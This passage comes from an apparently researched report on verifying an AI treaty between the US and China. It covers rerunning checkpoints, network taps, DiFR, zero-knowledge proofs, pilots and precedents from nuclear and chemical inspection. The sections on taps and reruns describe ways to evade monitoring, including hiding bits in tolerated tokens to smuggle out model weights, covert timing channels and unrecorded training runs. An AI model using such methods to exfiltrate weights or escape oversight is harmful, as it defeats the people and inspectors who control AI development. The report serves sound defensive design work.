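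The same procedure could help inspectors recognize several jobs as parts of one training run, which is hard to do from ordinary job records. Shavit suggests making developers generate every new model's starting parameters from a short declared seed, so that nobody could pass off a half-trained model as a new one. This doesn't work for post-training, which starts from an existing model. There, inspectors could match the checkpoint fingerprint at the end of one job to the one at the start of another, and so follow a model through the records without seeing it. An operator could prevent a match by slightly changing one parameter between jobs, but the second job would then start from a model with no recorded origin.

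### How many checks are enough

If prohibited work fills a share *p* of the recorded intervals and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding some of it is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of intervals contain prohibited work, checking 60 intervals at random has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. That chance is the same at a large facility as at a small one, provided that the share of prohibited intervals is the same.

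Under a treaty with fixed limits, however, the share depends on the facility's size, because a run of 10^24 FLOP takes up much less of a large facility's time than of a small one's. The table applies the formula to the example facility, using the smallest violations of the MIRI draft and the 90 days between chip register updates.

| Violation | Share of the facility's work | Checks for a 95% chance |
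|---|---|---|
| Training run, 16-bit at 40% of peak | 3.3% | About 90 |
| Training run, 8-bit at 50% of peak | 1.3% | About 230 |
| Post-training run, 16-bit at 40% of peak | 0.33% | About 920 |
| Post-training run, 8-bit at 50% of peak | 0.13% | About 2,300 |

Abilene has about a hundred times the computing capacity, so it would need about a hundred times as many checks. The cost relative to the size of the site would stay roughly the same.

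The computing time this takes depends on how much inspectors have to rerun. Repeating ten minutes of a job on 1,000 chips takes about 167 chip-hours. A sealed cluster of 40 chips, 1% of the example facility's total, would need just over four hours for each such check and about 40 days for 230 of them. It couldn't finish 920 checks of this size in a quarter. Shorter intervals would reduce the computing needed for each check but require more checkpoints. A four-day job with ten-minute intervals already produces 576, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

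Inspectors should sample by chip-time, not by job. Most jobs in the Shanghai logs were small evaluations, so a random sample of jobs could easily miss a single enormous training run. The formula also assumes that a check always detects prohibited work when it examines it. If checks detected it only half the time, 60 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding it instead of 95%.

The formula's most important assumption is that the records are complete. If the operator of the example facility trains a banned model for three days and keeps no record of it, all 60 checks will still pass, because inspectors can sample only from the records that exist. More checks would not help. The operator could also record the three days as idle time, which leaves nothing to rerun. Random checks can therefore establish that the declared work is genuine, but inspectors need another method to show that no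 other work took place.

In Shavit's design, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for the chips' own logs and signs of tampering. By Shavit's formula, checking about 62 of the example facility's 4,000 chips each month would give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the MIRI draft's training limit within 30 days. That is about 750 chips a year, and Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000. But the logging firmware would have to exist first, and rivals would have to trust it.

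### Network taps and what they capture

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, proposes using network taps to check that records are complete. Servers would be grouped behind a small number of network links, with a tap on each link. The taps could be added to existing data centers and wouldn't depend on the AI chips' own reports being accurate.

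A tap captures everything that crosses its link, including users' questions, the model's answers, files and administrators' logins. It cuts this traffic into pieces without interpreting it and sends the inspectorate only a fingerprint of each piece. The operator keeps the traffic itself. When the inspectorate later picks a fingerprint, the operator has to produce the matching traffic inside a sealed environment, along with whatever the computers there need to recreate the model's answers.

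The *Fingerprinting* paper estimates that a site with 100,000 chips would need at most about 1,260 petabytes a year to store this traffic. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the real figure would probably be far lower.

The harder problem is who builds the devices, because neither side would trust the other's chips. The tap has to read the operator's traffic, but the inspectorate has to trust the fingerprints it produces, so Cankaya assumes that the inspecting side supplies the tap. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own electronics, and the only parts both must trust are simple enough to inspect.

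| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Glass splitters that copy the light in a fiber | Both sides | Either side can examine one under a microscope |
| Tap that computes the fingerprints | Inspectorate | The operator recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic |
| Relay that resends the fingerprints at regular times | Operator | The inspectorate's device compares what it sent with what came out |
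| Computers in the sealed environment | Each side relies on its own | Nothing leaves unless their answers agree |

The relay is there because a dishonest tap could send correct fingerprints but hide a message in the tiny delays between them. The operator might hide messages in its own traffic the same way, so the taps include a device that resends the traffic on a fixed schedule and overwrites any parts of the network headers that could carry a hidden message. When the device needs a random number, both sides contribute one and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result.

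The sealed environment would contain at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the operator's side, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. Each would use different hardware and software so that one flaw couldn't compromise them all. The fast AI chips that do the reruns wouldn't need to be trustworthy. A simpler computer would give them the inputs but not the recorded answer, so a tampered chip couldn't copy it.

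Harack proposes a neutral data center under joint oversight for this purpose. Cankaya would prefer a sealed environment inside each facility, so that confidential data never leaves the site even in encrypted form, but concedes that more environments mean more places where information could leak. If the inspecting side deliberately makes its cluster disagree with the others, the check produces no result, and the missing result can itself reveal one bit of information. The two sides would need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

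### Why the taps don't replace hardware inspection

A tap is useful only if data can't bypass it. An undeclared cable, a hidden radio or a drive in someone's pocket could carry a secretly trained model out of the building without leaving a fingerprint. The *System overview* draft therefore makes physical security a prerequisite. Someone would have to continuously monitor the site's perimeter, the taps' cabling, who entered the data center and which devices they touched. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors would also check random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals.

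The sealed environments would need even stricter protection, because they would hold model parameters and customer data alongside computers that a rival had built. A leak of just a few bits from a sealed environment might matter to a treaty, though the same leak from the main halls hardly would. A sealed environment could be as small as three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data center.

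In this design, the records can't be trusted without access to the hardware, so a state couldn't offer fingerprints and sealed reruns as a way to keep inspectors out of its buildings. This is a problem for the MIRI draft treaty, which proposes less physical access and more automated monitoring at sites that matter to national security. If nobody the inspectorate trusts is watching the cables at those sites, the automated evidence is much weaker.

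Guarding the cables also doesn't reveal everything that happens behind them. The *Fingerprinting* paper says that taps on the outside links don't directly stop a secret training run, but make it hard to get the resulting model out. To rule out the run, inspectors would still have to account for the chips' time. Cankaya suggests supporting that accounting with memory tests. The inspectorate fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for random parts of it under a strict time limit. A machine secretly holding a model wouldn't have room for all the data it needs to answer correctly. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their drives would take hours, and researchers haven't yet demonstrated the finer-grained versions over a network.

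Training jobs are harder to tap than inference. An inference service can run on a few hundred chips that exchange only text and files with the outside. A training run may occupy a whole data center, so taps at the edge would capture very little of it. Taps on the internal links would capture much more, but Baker and colleagues estimate that each would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors could keep only random samples. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready, which leaves a considerable gap for a treaty whose main rule concerns training.

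### Reruns that don't quite match

A rerun should ideally give exactly the recorded result, but AI chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation. The chips round numbers as they go, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On a real chip, the order can depend on how many other users' requests it is handling at the time.

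Such tiny differences occasionally change which token a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its top-ranked token, and produced 80 different answers. A sealed environment that required identical text would therefore often flag honest operators by mistake.

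DiFR instead measures how far each recorded token is from the one the inspector's computer would have chosen. A model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each so that its answers vary. If both sides use the same random seed, they add the same numbers. The inspector's computer reads the recorded answer and calculates, at each position:

gap = adjusted score of its own choice − adjusted score of the recorded token

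The gap is zero if the two tokens agree, and small if they differ only because rounding changed a close choice. For example, the inspector's computer might give "large" an adjusted score of 5.00 and "big" 4.98, while the operator's chip ranked "big" first, for a gap of 0.02. Larger gaps should appear much more often if the operator used a different model from the one it declared. Inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and compare the average with results from machines known to have run the declared model.

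In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits per parameter. Checking an answer is also faster than producing it, because a model can often read a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one. The results were weaker when the honest machines included different kinds of chips. For one of the two models in that comparison, honest results varied more, which made a small change in the randomness setting harder to detect.

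Reruns could help detect reinforcement learning disguised as service to users, the disguise that telemetry is worst at detecting. The model's attempts during this training are genuine outputs, so they would pass a rerun with the parameters that produced them. But training keeps changing the parameters, so if the operator declared one fixed model for the whole month, reruns should match later answers less and less closely. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this, and early updates might change the model too little to notice.

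The tolerance that protects honest operators also lets a dishonest one hide information in the output. By choosing among the tokens that a rerun would accept, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, according to the *Fingerprinting* paper. On 200,000 chips generating text at full speed, that is about 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the example facility's operator could smuggle out a 70-billion-parameter model in about 16 days.

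Exact reruns would remove this leak. Cankaya argues that they are possible for inference if the operator logs a few details, such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. A reader of the draft objected that every part of a very complicated system would have to behave identically, and that any update might break this. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader then accepted the argument for inference but not for training. In training, small differences accumulate from one step to the next, so Shavit proposed rerunning short stretches from saved checkpoints and accepting results that are close enough.

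### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed environment unnecessary. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without learning the private inputs. An operator could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular answer, while keeping the model's parameters on its own machines.

The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, the pass itself would take about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. A more general system from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

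Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these figures. Karvonen and colleagues call current proofs impractical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days with a separate proof for every token. Cankaya proposes proving each finished answer in one pass, which takes 13 minutes, and checking only a random sample of answers. At that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers from a fleet of 200,000 chips broke the rules.

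Cankaya's approach makes proofs look feasible for spot checks on inference. The 2,300 checks in the table above would take one A100 about three weeks if each covered one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. If zkLLM's proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far, checking a model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as long.

Training is harder to prove than inference. One step of training a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 million tokens takes about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP. If proofs of training had the same overhead as zkLLM, proving that step would take an A100 about three years, and the run might have 150,000 steps. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says some groups are working on proofs of how much computation a training run used. The report treats evidence about training as a direction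 for future research, but describes real-time proofs of inference for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Two other problems would remain even if proofs took little computation. Proofs work with whole numbers, so they don't naturally reproduce the rounding on AI chips, and Cankaya considers reproducing it exactly inside a proof an open problem. Proofs also don't cover work that the operator never declared, so inspectors would still need to count the chips, guard the cables and meter the power.

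### The first pilots

Companies have begun to build parts of these systems. The hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The post dates from after July 2026 and reports no results.

The other pilot is a test site inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the company is equipping two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, to support claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will then try to defeat the system while it handles real work. Lucid won't see their test plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18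 months, and its announcement contains no results either.

That independence is valuable because most evidence on these methods comes from the people who designed them. The published failures so far come from earlier research, such as the invented training histories that fooled the method Shavit built on. Lucid cites an assessment by Amodo that the basic algorithms have advanced well but that secure computers for rerunning work, reliable tap installation and physical security are "not on track". When Lucid wrote, nobody had begun an organized effort to break a recomputation system.

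One demonstration has succeeded among cooperative partners. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on private data from several organizations without revealing the data to one another. All of them could inspect the code. The demonstration relied on the confidential computing features of recent chips. Harack thinks these features are good enough to protect commercial secrets, but perhaps not against a determined great power. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that they are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes.

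The pilots are far from the precision that the MIRI draft would require. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, but at the example facility, 10% of a month's computing is about one banned training run. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

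## What states conceded in nuclear, chemical and biological inspection

Network taps and sealed reruns are new, but governments have argued for decades over how much inspectors may see at plants with both peaceful and military uses. In the nuclear and chemical treaties, governments agreed to let inspectors see records as well as equipment, with limits to protect secrets, but they could not reach agreement in the biological negotiations.

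### Nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects each state under an agreement with that state. The standard terms for states that have renounced nuclear weapons appear in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Inspectors must promptly detect when a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use. They mainly do this by accounting for the material, supported by seals and cameras.

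INFCIRC/153 requires two kinds of records. Accounting records list every change in the amount of material, the measurements behind the stock figures, and any corrections. Operating records show where those figures came from, including, for example, how tanks and instruments were calibrated and what staff did to find the cause and size of an accidental loss. The state must keep both for at least five years, and inspectors may examine them. According to a later IAEA paper, the main goal of inspection is to confirm that a facility's records are correct.

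Inspectors do this by comparing the records with the material:

1. The IAEA uses the plant's design information to divide it into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves.
2. Staff measure all the material in an area. This is the physical inventory.
3. They then record each addition and removal, which gives a running total called the book inventory.
4. At the end of the period, staff measure the material again. Inspectors watch, check the instruments and take measurements of their own.
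5. The IAEA reports the difference between the two totals, along with the limits of accuracy:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,800. The books should show 10,200. If the measured stock is 10,196, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the scale may be slightly inaccurate.

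Small measurement errors can hide significant losses at large plants. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) puts the accuracy of weighing a cylinder at about 1 to 5 kilograms. A product cylinder holds about 2.5 tonnes, so an error of 5 kilograms is 0.2%. If a plant shipped 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year containing 4% uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, the same error in every cylinder would add up to about 80 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than the 75 kilograms whose loss the IAEA aims to detect within a year for such material, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). Nuclear accounting therefore has the same problem at large facilities as reconciling chip-time with job records, and the IAEA has never relied on accounting alone.

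INFCIRC/153 also protects states' secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it may not pass what it learns to other states. If a state considers design information especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on the state's premises, provided they can look at it again later. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in a process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without watching the step itself. States may turn down individual inspectors too, although repeated refusals can go to the IAEA's board.

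On routine visits, nuclear inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" agreed for that plant, but they may examine all the records that the agreement requires. The standard nuclear agreement therefore gives them fuller access to records than to the building, which is roughly the reverse of hardware-only inspection. States could accept this fairly easily because the records are mostly weights and measurements. A list of AI training jobs would reveal more about its owner's plans.

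### Who may enter the centrifuge hall

The accounting rules left one dispute unsettled for years. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. A centrifuge plant raises the uranium-235 share by spinning uranium gas in long chains of machines called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material. By Boyer's figures, reaching 3.5% already takes about 63% of the work needed to reach 90%.

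An inspector at an enrichment plant therefore faces much the same problem as an inspector at an AI data center. By Boyer's rule of thumb, it takes about 5,000 units of separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) to turn natural uranium into a significant quantity of weapons material. A plant with a capacity of a million units a year could do that much work in under two days, not counting the time needed to rearrange the plant. The example data center would take about three days to complete the smallest training run that the MIRI draft bans.

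Owners wanted to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls because centrifuge designs were commercially valuable and would help anyone trying to build a bomb. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the Dutch plant at Almelo refused to let inspectors into the cascade hall. He says the IAEA could work outside the hall, but from there it could give no assurance that the plant wasn't enriching uranium further than declared. Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disputes delayed a standard approach to inspection for more than a decade.

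In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with two inspectorates, the IAEA and the European body Euratom, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. The six were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany.

In an American paper for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access at the Portsmouth*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for inspecting a plant planned in Ohio. They narrowed these to ten candidates, which fall into five groups.

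| Option | Who handles the instruments | Estimated entry by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Portable radiation detectors, used in the hall or from its overhead crane | Inspectors | Weekly to monthly |
| Fixed and portable detectors together | Inspectors | Quarterly |
| Fixed detectors in the hall or the crane bays | Inspectors install them | Quarterly to annually |
| Detectors on the roof or behind openings in the walls | Inspectors | Little or none |
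| Sealed detectors, with cameras or location devices to show where they are | Plant staff | Little or none |

Gordon and colleagues noted that even with the options in the last two rows, inspectors might still have to enter from time to time to confirm the assumptions behind the remote measurements. They also rejected having an employee carry a camera around the hall for the inspectors. The plant would control the camera and the recorder, so the employee could film the wrong machine. The same objection applies to telemetry that an AI operator collects for an inspectorate.

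Walker's research, described in the Belfer Center's *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards for Gas Centrifuge*, indicates that political compromise largely settled the question of access, although the project was supposed to be a technical forum. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment program, struggled to agree with one another. By late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch government would make its own arrangement for Almelo.

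In February 1983 the participants agreed on what they called limited-frequency unannounced access. Under this arrangement, as Boyer describes it, inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall at random times, between 4 and 12 times a year at plants with a capacity below a million units. The operator has to let them in within two hours, under procedures negotiated in advance to protect its designs. Two hours is presumably long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to rebuild a cascade. Outside the hall, inspectors continue to audit records and weigh cylinders.

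The measurements inside were also meant to reveal as little as possible. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* describes a test that shows whether the uranium is below 20% enrichment, the line above which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts it as highly enriched, without revealing the exact level. A sealed rerun that reports only "all passed" would apply the same principle to AI. The project also aimed for rules that applied equally to every technology holder, so no company would have to open its halls while a competitor kept its own closed.

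The IAEA was still using the same basic compromise in 2009, with additions such as swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test for tiny particles of highly enriched uranium. Boyer calls swipe sampling a powerful tool, and it can expose production that ended before the visit. But plants have grown much larger since 1983. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated ways of misusing a modern plant and concluded that detecting such misuse in time remains a challenge.

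The most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs came from an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. This is only weak evidence that employees are a bigger risk than inspectors, because inspectors had hardly been inside the centrifuge halls at the time.

### Managed access at chemical plants

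The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extended inspection to the large commercial chemical industry. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared plants to check that production matches what the state reported. They may examine records they consider relevant and interview staff with government representatives present. At plants that handle lower-risk chemicals, they see records only if they and the state agree that it would help.

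The convention also lets one member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team through the perimeter, but inspectors may monitor the exits in the meantime.

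Inside the site, the state may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's Verification Annex lists the permitted measures. Staff may clear sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The state may have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

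A state that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is unrelated to the suspected violation. The state could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

A separate annex protects information after it leaves the plant. The organization may request only what it needs, and it grades documents by sensitivity and limits who can read them. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. A special commission can hear disputes between members over leaks. But the organization is not liable if an employee breaks the rules, so a company that lost a valuable secret might struggle to get compensation.

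Managed access is an attractive model for AI. Its random selection and yes-or-no tests would transfer well, but its treatment of computers would not. At a chemical plant, a blank screen usually hides little that inspectors need, because they can sample the pipes and drains. In a data center, the logs that the screen would show may be the only evidence of what the chips did. A delay of 108 hours is also much more dangerous in a data center, because an operator can rewrite a log in an afternoon, while a chemical residue is hard to remove completely. An AI treaty that copied the delay would need the operator to have sent commitments to its logs beforehand.

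Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to commercial plants under the convention, so companies can evidently tolerate regular inspection. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and nobody knows how effective managed access would be against a state with something to hide. The United States also weakened its own commitment in its 1998 implementing law by letting the president refuse inspections that might threaten national security and prohibiting inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

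### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared certain facilities, such as biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants. Small teams would have made short visits to some of these facilities, chosen at random, and members could have requested investigations of suspected violations.

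On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegations that the United States could not support the text even with changes. The negotiations operated by consensus and did not recover. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

Commercial secrecy was one of the reasons Mahley gave. The American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against routine visits, while American chemical manufacturers had helped negotiate the chemical treaty and supported its ratification. Drug companies had more to lose from a single lapse, because much of a product's value can lie in one strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows. A visitor who took a few living cells could grow more, but a few drops of an industrial chemical would give a competitor much less.

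But Mahley also argued that the protocol would not work. Biological weapons need little space or specialized equipment, and legitimate laboratories do much of the same work, so visits to declared sites would probably miss a violation. He thought the protocol would do little to deter states that wanted such weapons, could expose American biodefense work, and might undermine export controls on sensitive equipment. That September, the press revealed several secret American biodefense projects, which suggests that the government wanted to protect its own secrets as well as those of drug companies.

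It is hard to say how much industry's fears mattered by themselves, because the Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol in 2009, on the grounds that it could not provide meaningful verification. Supporters complained that negotiators had already weakened the protocol to satisfy the United States and its industry, and that the United States then rejected it as too weak. If they were right, secrecy hurt the protocol indirectly, because each restriction on the visits made them less useful, until they no longer seemed worth the remaining burden. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they removed checkpoint histories, reruns and private interviews one at a time, and were left defending inspections that showed only a list of job names.

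### What carries over to computing

Some of the nuclear rules could go into an AI treaty with little change. Operators could keep job records for five years, document how they calibrated their meters, and explain what they did about lost logs. Inspectors could read sensitive network settings on the state's premises. For a secret project, the treaty could borrow the special material balance area, with inspectors sealing off a group of chips and metering the power and data crossing the boundary. They would learn less than they do from weighing uranium, because they couldn't tell from the power reading whether a megawatt-hour went to training or inference.

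Nuclear accounting depends on material that inspectors can still test after the records are written. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA analyzed samples and found signs of several operations over several years, which helped prove that the declaration was false.

A finished computation leaves no such material in the chips. The model, any checkpoints and the logs remain, but the operator can delete or move them all. Copying a model also leaves no gap in the stock, unlike removing a cylinder of uranium. In that respect a model is more like a culture of bacteria, which can grow again from a tiny sample. Computing is easier to inspect than biology in one important way, because training a large model takes a great many scarce chips that inspectors can count.

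Rerunning past work is the closest equivalent to reweighing uranium, but it can't reveal undeclared work. Inspectors would need instruments that run continuously to detect that. Occasional visits would be much less useful than they are at an enrichment plant, where rearranged pipes and stray particles may remain until the next inspection. Inspectors who made 12 brief visits a year to the example facility, at random times, would have only about a 9% chance of arriving during a particular three-day training run.

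INFCIRC/153 was written for countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept inspection voluntarily and on narrower terms. Britain, for instance, accepts IAEA safeguards "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (UK government, 2018). Such exclusions do limited harm to the treaty, because it allows those five states to have nuclear weapons. A halt on superintelligence, by contrast, would bind the most powerful states above all, and a military data center exempt from inspection would be an obvious place to break it.

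The Hexapartite states were friendly with each other, had similar technology to protect, and mostly wanted to assure the world that their plants were peaceful, but they still needed more than two years to agree on access to one kind of building. The United States and China would each be opening their leading industry to their main rival. They would also have to decide what the inspectorate could tell each of them. If it followed the IAEA's rules, the inspectorate could report its conclusions but keep the detailed evidence from other states. This would protect companies' secrets, but each government would have to trust conclusions about its rival that it could not check.

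The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that rivals like the United States and China can accept inspectors in commercial plants. But neither country expected chemical weapons to decide which of them would be stronger, and their most valuable companies did not make the chemicals that inspectors counted.

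## How much access current proposals ask for and states might accept

Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to let inspectors into an industry that both regard as vital to their power. Wasil and colleagues divide verification methods into those that need little or no access, such as satellite images, those that need the inspected state's approval, and those that need rules about the chips themselves. Any visit to a data center needs the state's approval, whether inspectors want to count racks or read code, so a treaty can include only the access that both states will accept.

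### The terms on offer

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips in declared facilities, which Scher and colleagues think robust monitoring probably requires. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. If engineers later built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, fewer inspections would be needed. But the inspectorate would still have to know where the chips were, because an owner could decline to install the new firmware.

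The draft also goes well beyond hardware. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done banned research. They would almost certainly need to read the training code, and might need to see some of the data. The potential harm to a developer would depend heavily on whether inspectors could copy that code or take a storage device out of the building. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks. They expect negotiators to settle many details in annexes, much as the IAEA agrees on inspection terms with each country.

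Inspectors could use different methods at different sites. A data center that had trained leading models might get closer monitoring than one that had only served users, and a military site might get fewer foreign visitors. Varying the methods is sensible, but it could make the treaty look unfair, especially if one state classified many more of its data centers as sensitive than others did. If no method gave enough assurance at a site, its chips would have to be switched off.

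The MIRI draft's voting rules could weaken its inspections. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block an inspection of its own facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering. A blocked inspection would also look suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what the chips had done.

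A commentary in AI Frontiers proposed much wider access in August 2026, under the name whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies in both countries, and read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and compute telemetry. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security sees. According to the commentary, companies already collect much of this information, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could have AI agents search the material for possible violations, then question the employees involved.

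Whole-lab inspection would show what the work was for, which chip counts and job records mostly can't. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing and ask whether they were research into more capable models. They could see which skills a post-training dataset was meant to improve. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or how much computing a company used to run its own models internally. Whole-lab inspection is therefore best suited to finding disguised reinforcement learning and prohibited research, the violations that are hardest to detect from other evidence.

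Whole-lab inspection is weaker against a government that organizes the cheating itself, because a secret team could stay off the company's chat system and code repositories. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing at visible projects, then checking satellite images and electricity use. That might well expose a project large enough to rival the leading companies, but it could easily miss 130 H100-equivalents, which are enough to complete the smallest training run the MIRI draft bans within 90 days of starting it. But whole-lab inspection is meant to enforce a slowdown among leading developers, and a serious violation of such an agreement would probably involve many more chips.

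AI Frontiers compares the inspectors it proposes to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. The comparison supports inspecting hardware better than it supports reading work logs, because inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build better ones, but reading a developer's code shows them how it trains its models.

Privacy-preserving designs, such as the sealed reruns in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, try to avoid that problem by letting only agreed answers leave the site. An inspectorate might learn that every sampled job matched its declaration without learning anything about how the models worked.

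| Proposal | What inspectors see | Protection for secrets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-only inspection | Chips, racks, cabling, cooling and power | No access to software or records | Switching off most chips at large sites |
| MIRI draft | Chips, how they are used, and the methods of permitted runs | Lighter physical access at sensitive sites | A lasting presence on site until remote monitoring matures |
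| Whole-lab inspection | Staff, messages, work logs, code and telemetry | Very little, though both sides give up the same things | Company systems that show the real work |
| Privacy-preserving designs | Agreed answers about sampled records | Sealed computers and limits on what leaves | Equipment that both sides trust, much of it unfinished |

The last two proposals disagree mainly about time. Sealed computers that a hostile state can't defeat may take years to develop, and AI Frontiers argues that states don't need to wait if they are willing to expose their companies now. Harack and colleagues think early research and policy work could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. A government that wants to keep its secrets therefore has good reason to fund this work before it needs a treaty.

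### A paper from both countries

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes three complementary approaches the two countries might use to verify AI commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Presumably, oversight covers inspectors and auditors, proof covers cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure covers monitoring built into chips or data centers. If so, whole-lab inspection relies almost entirely on oversight, while the MIRI draft would start with oversight and move toward infrastructure.

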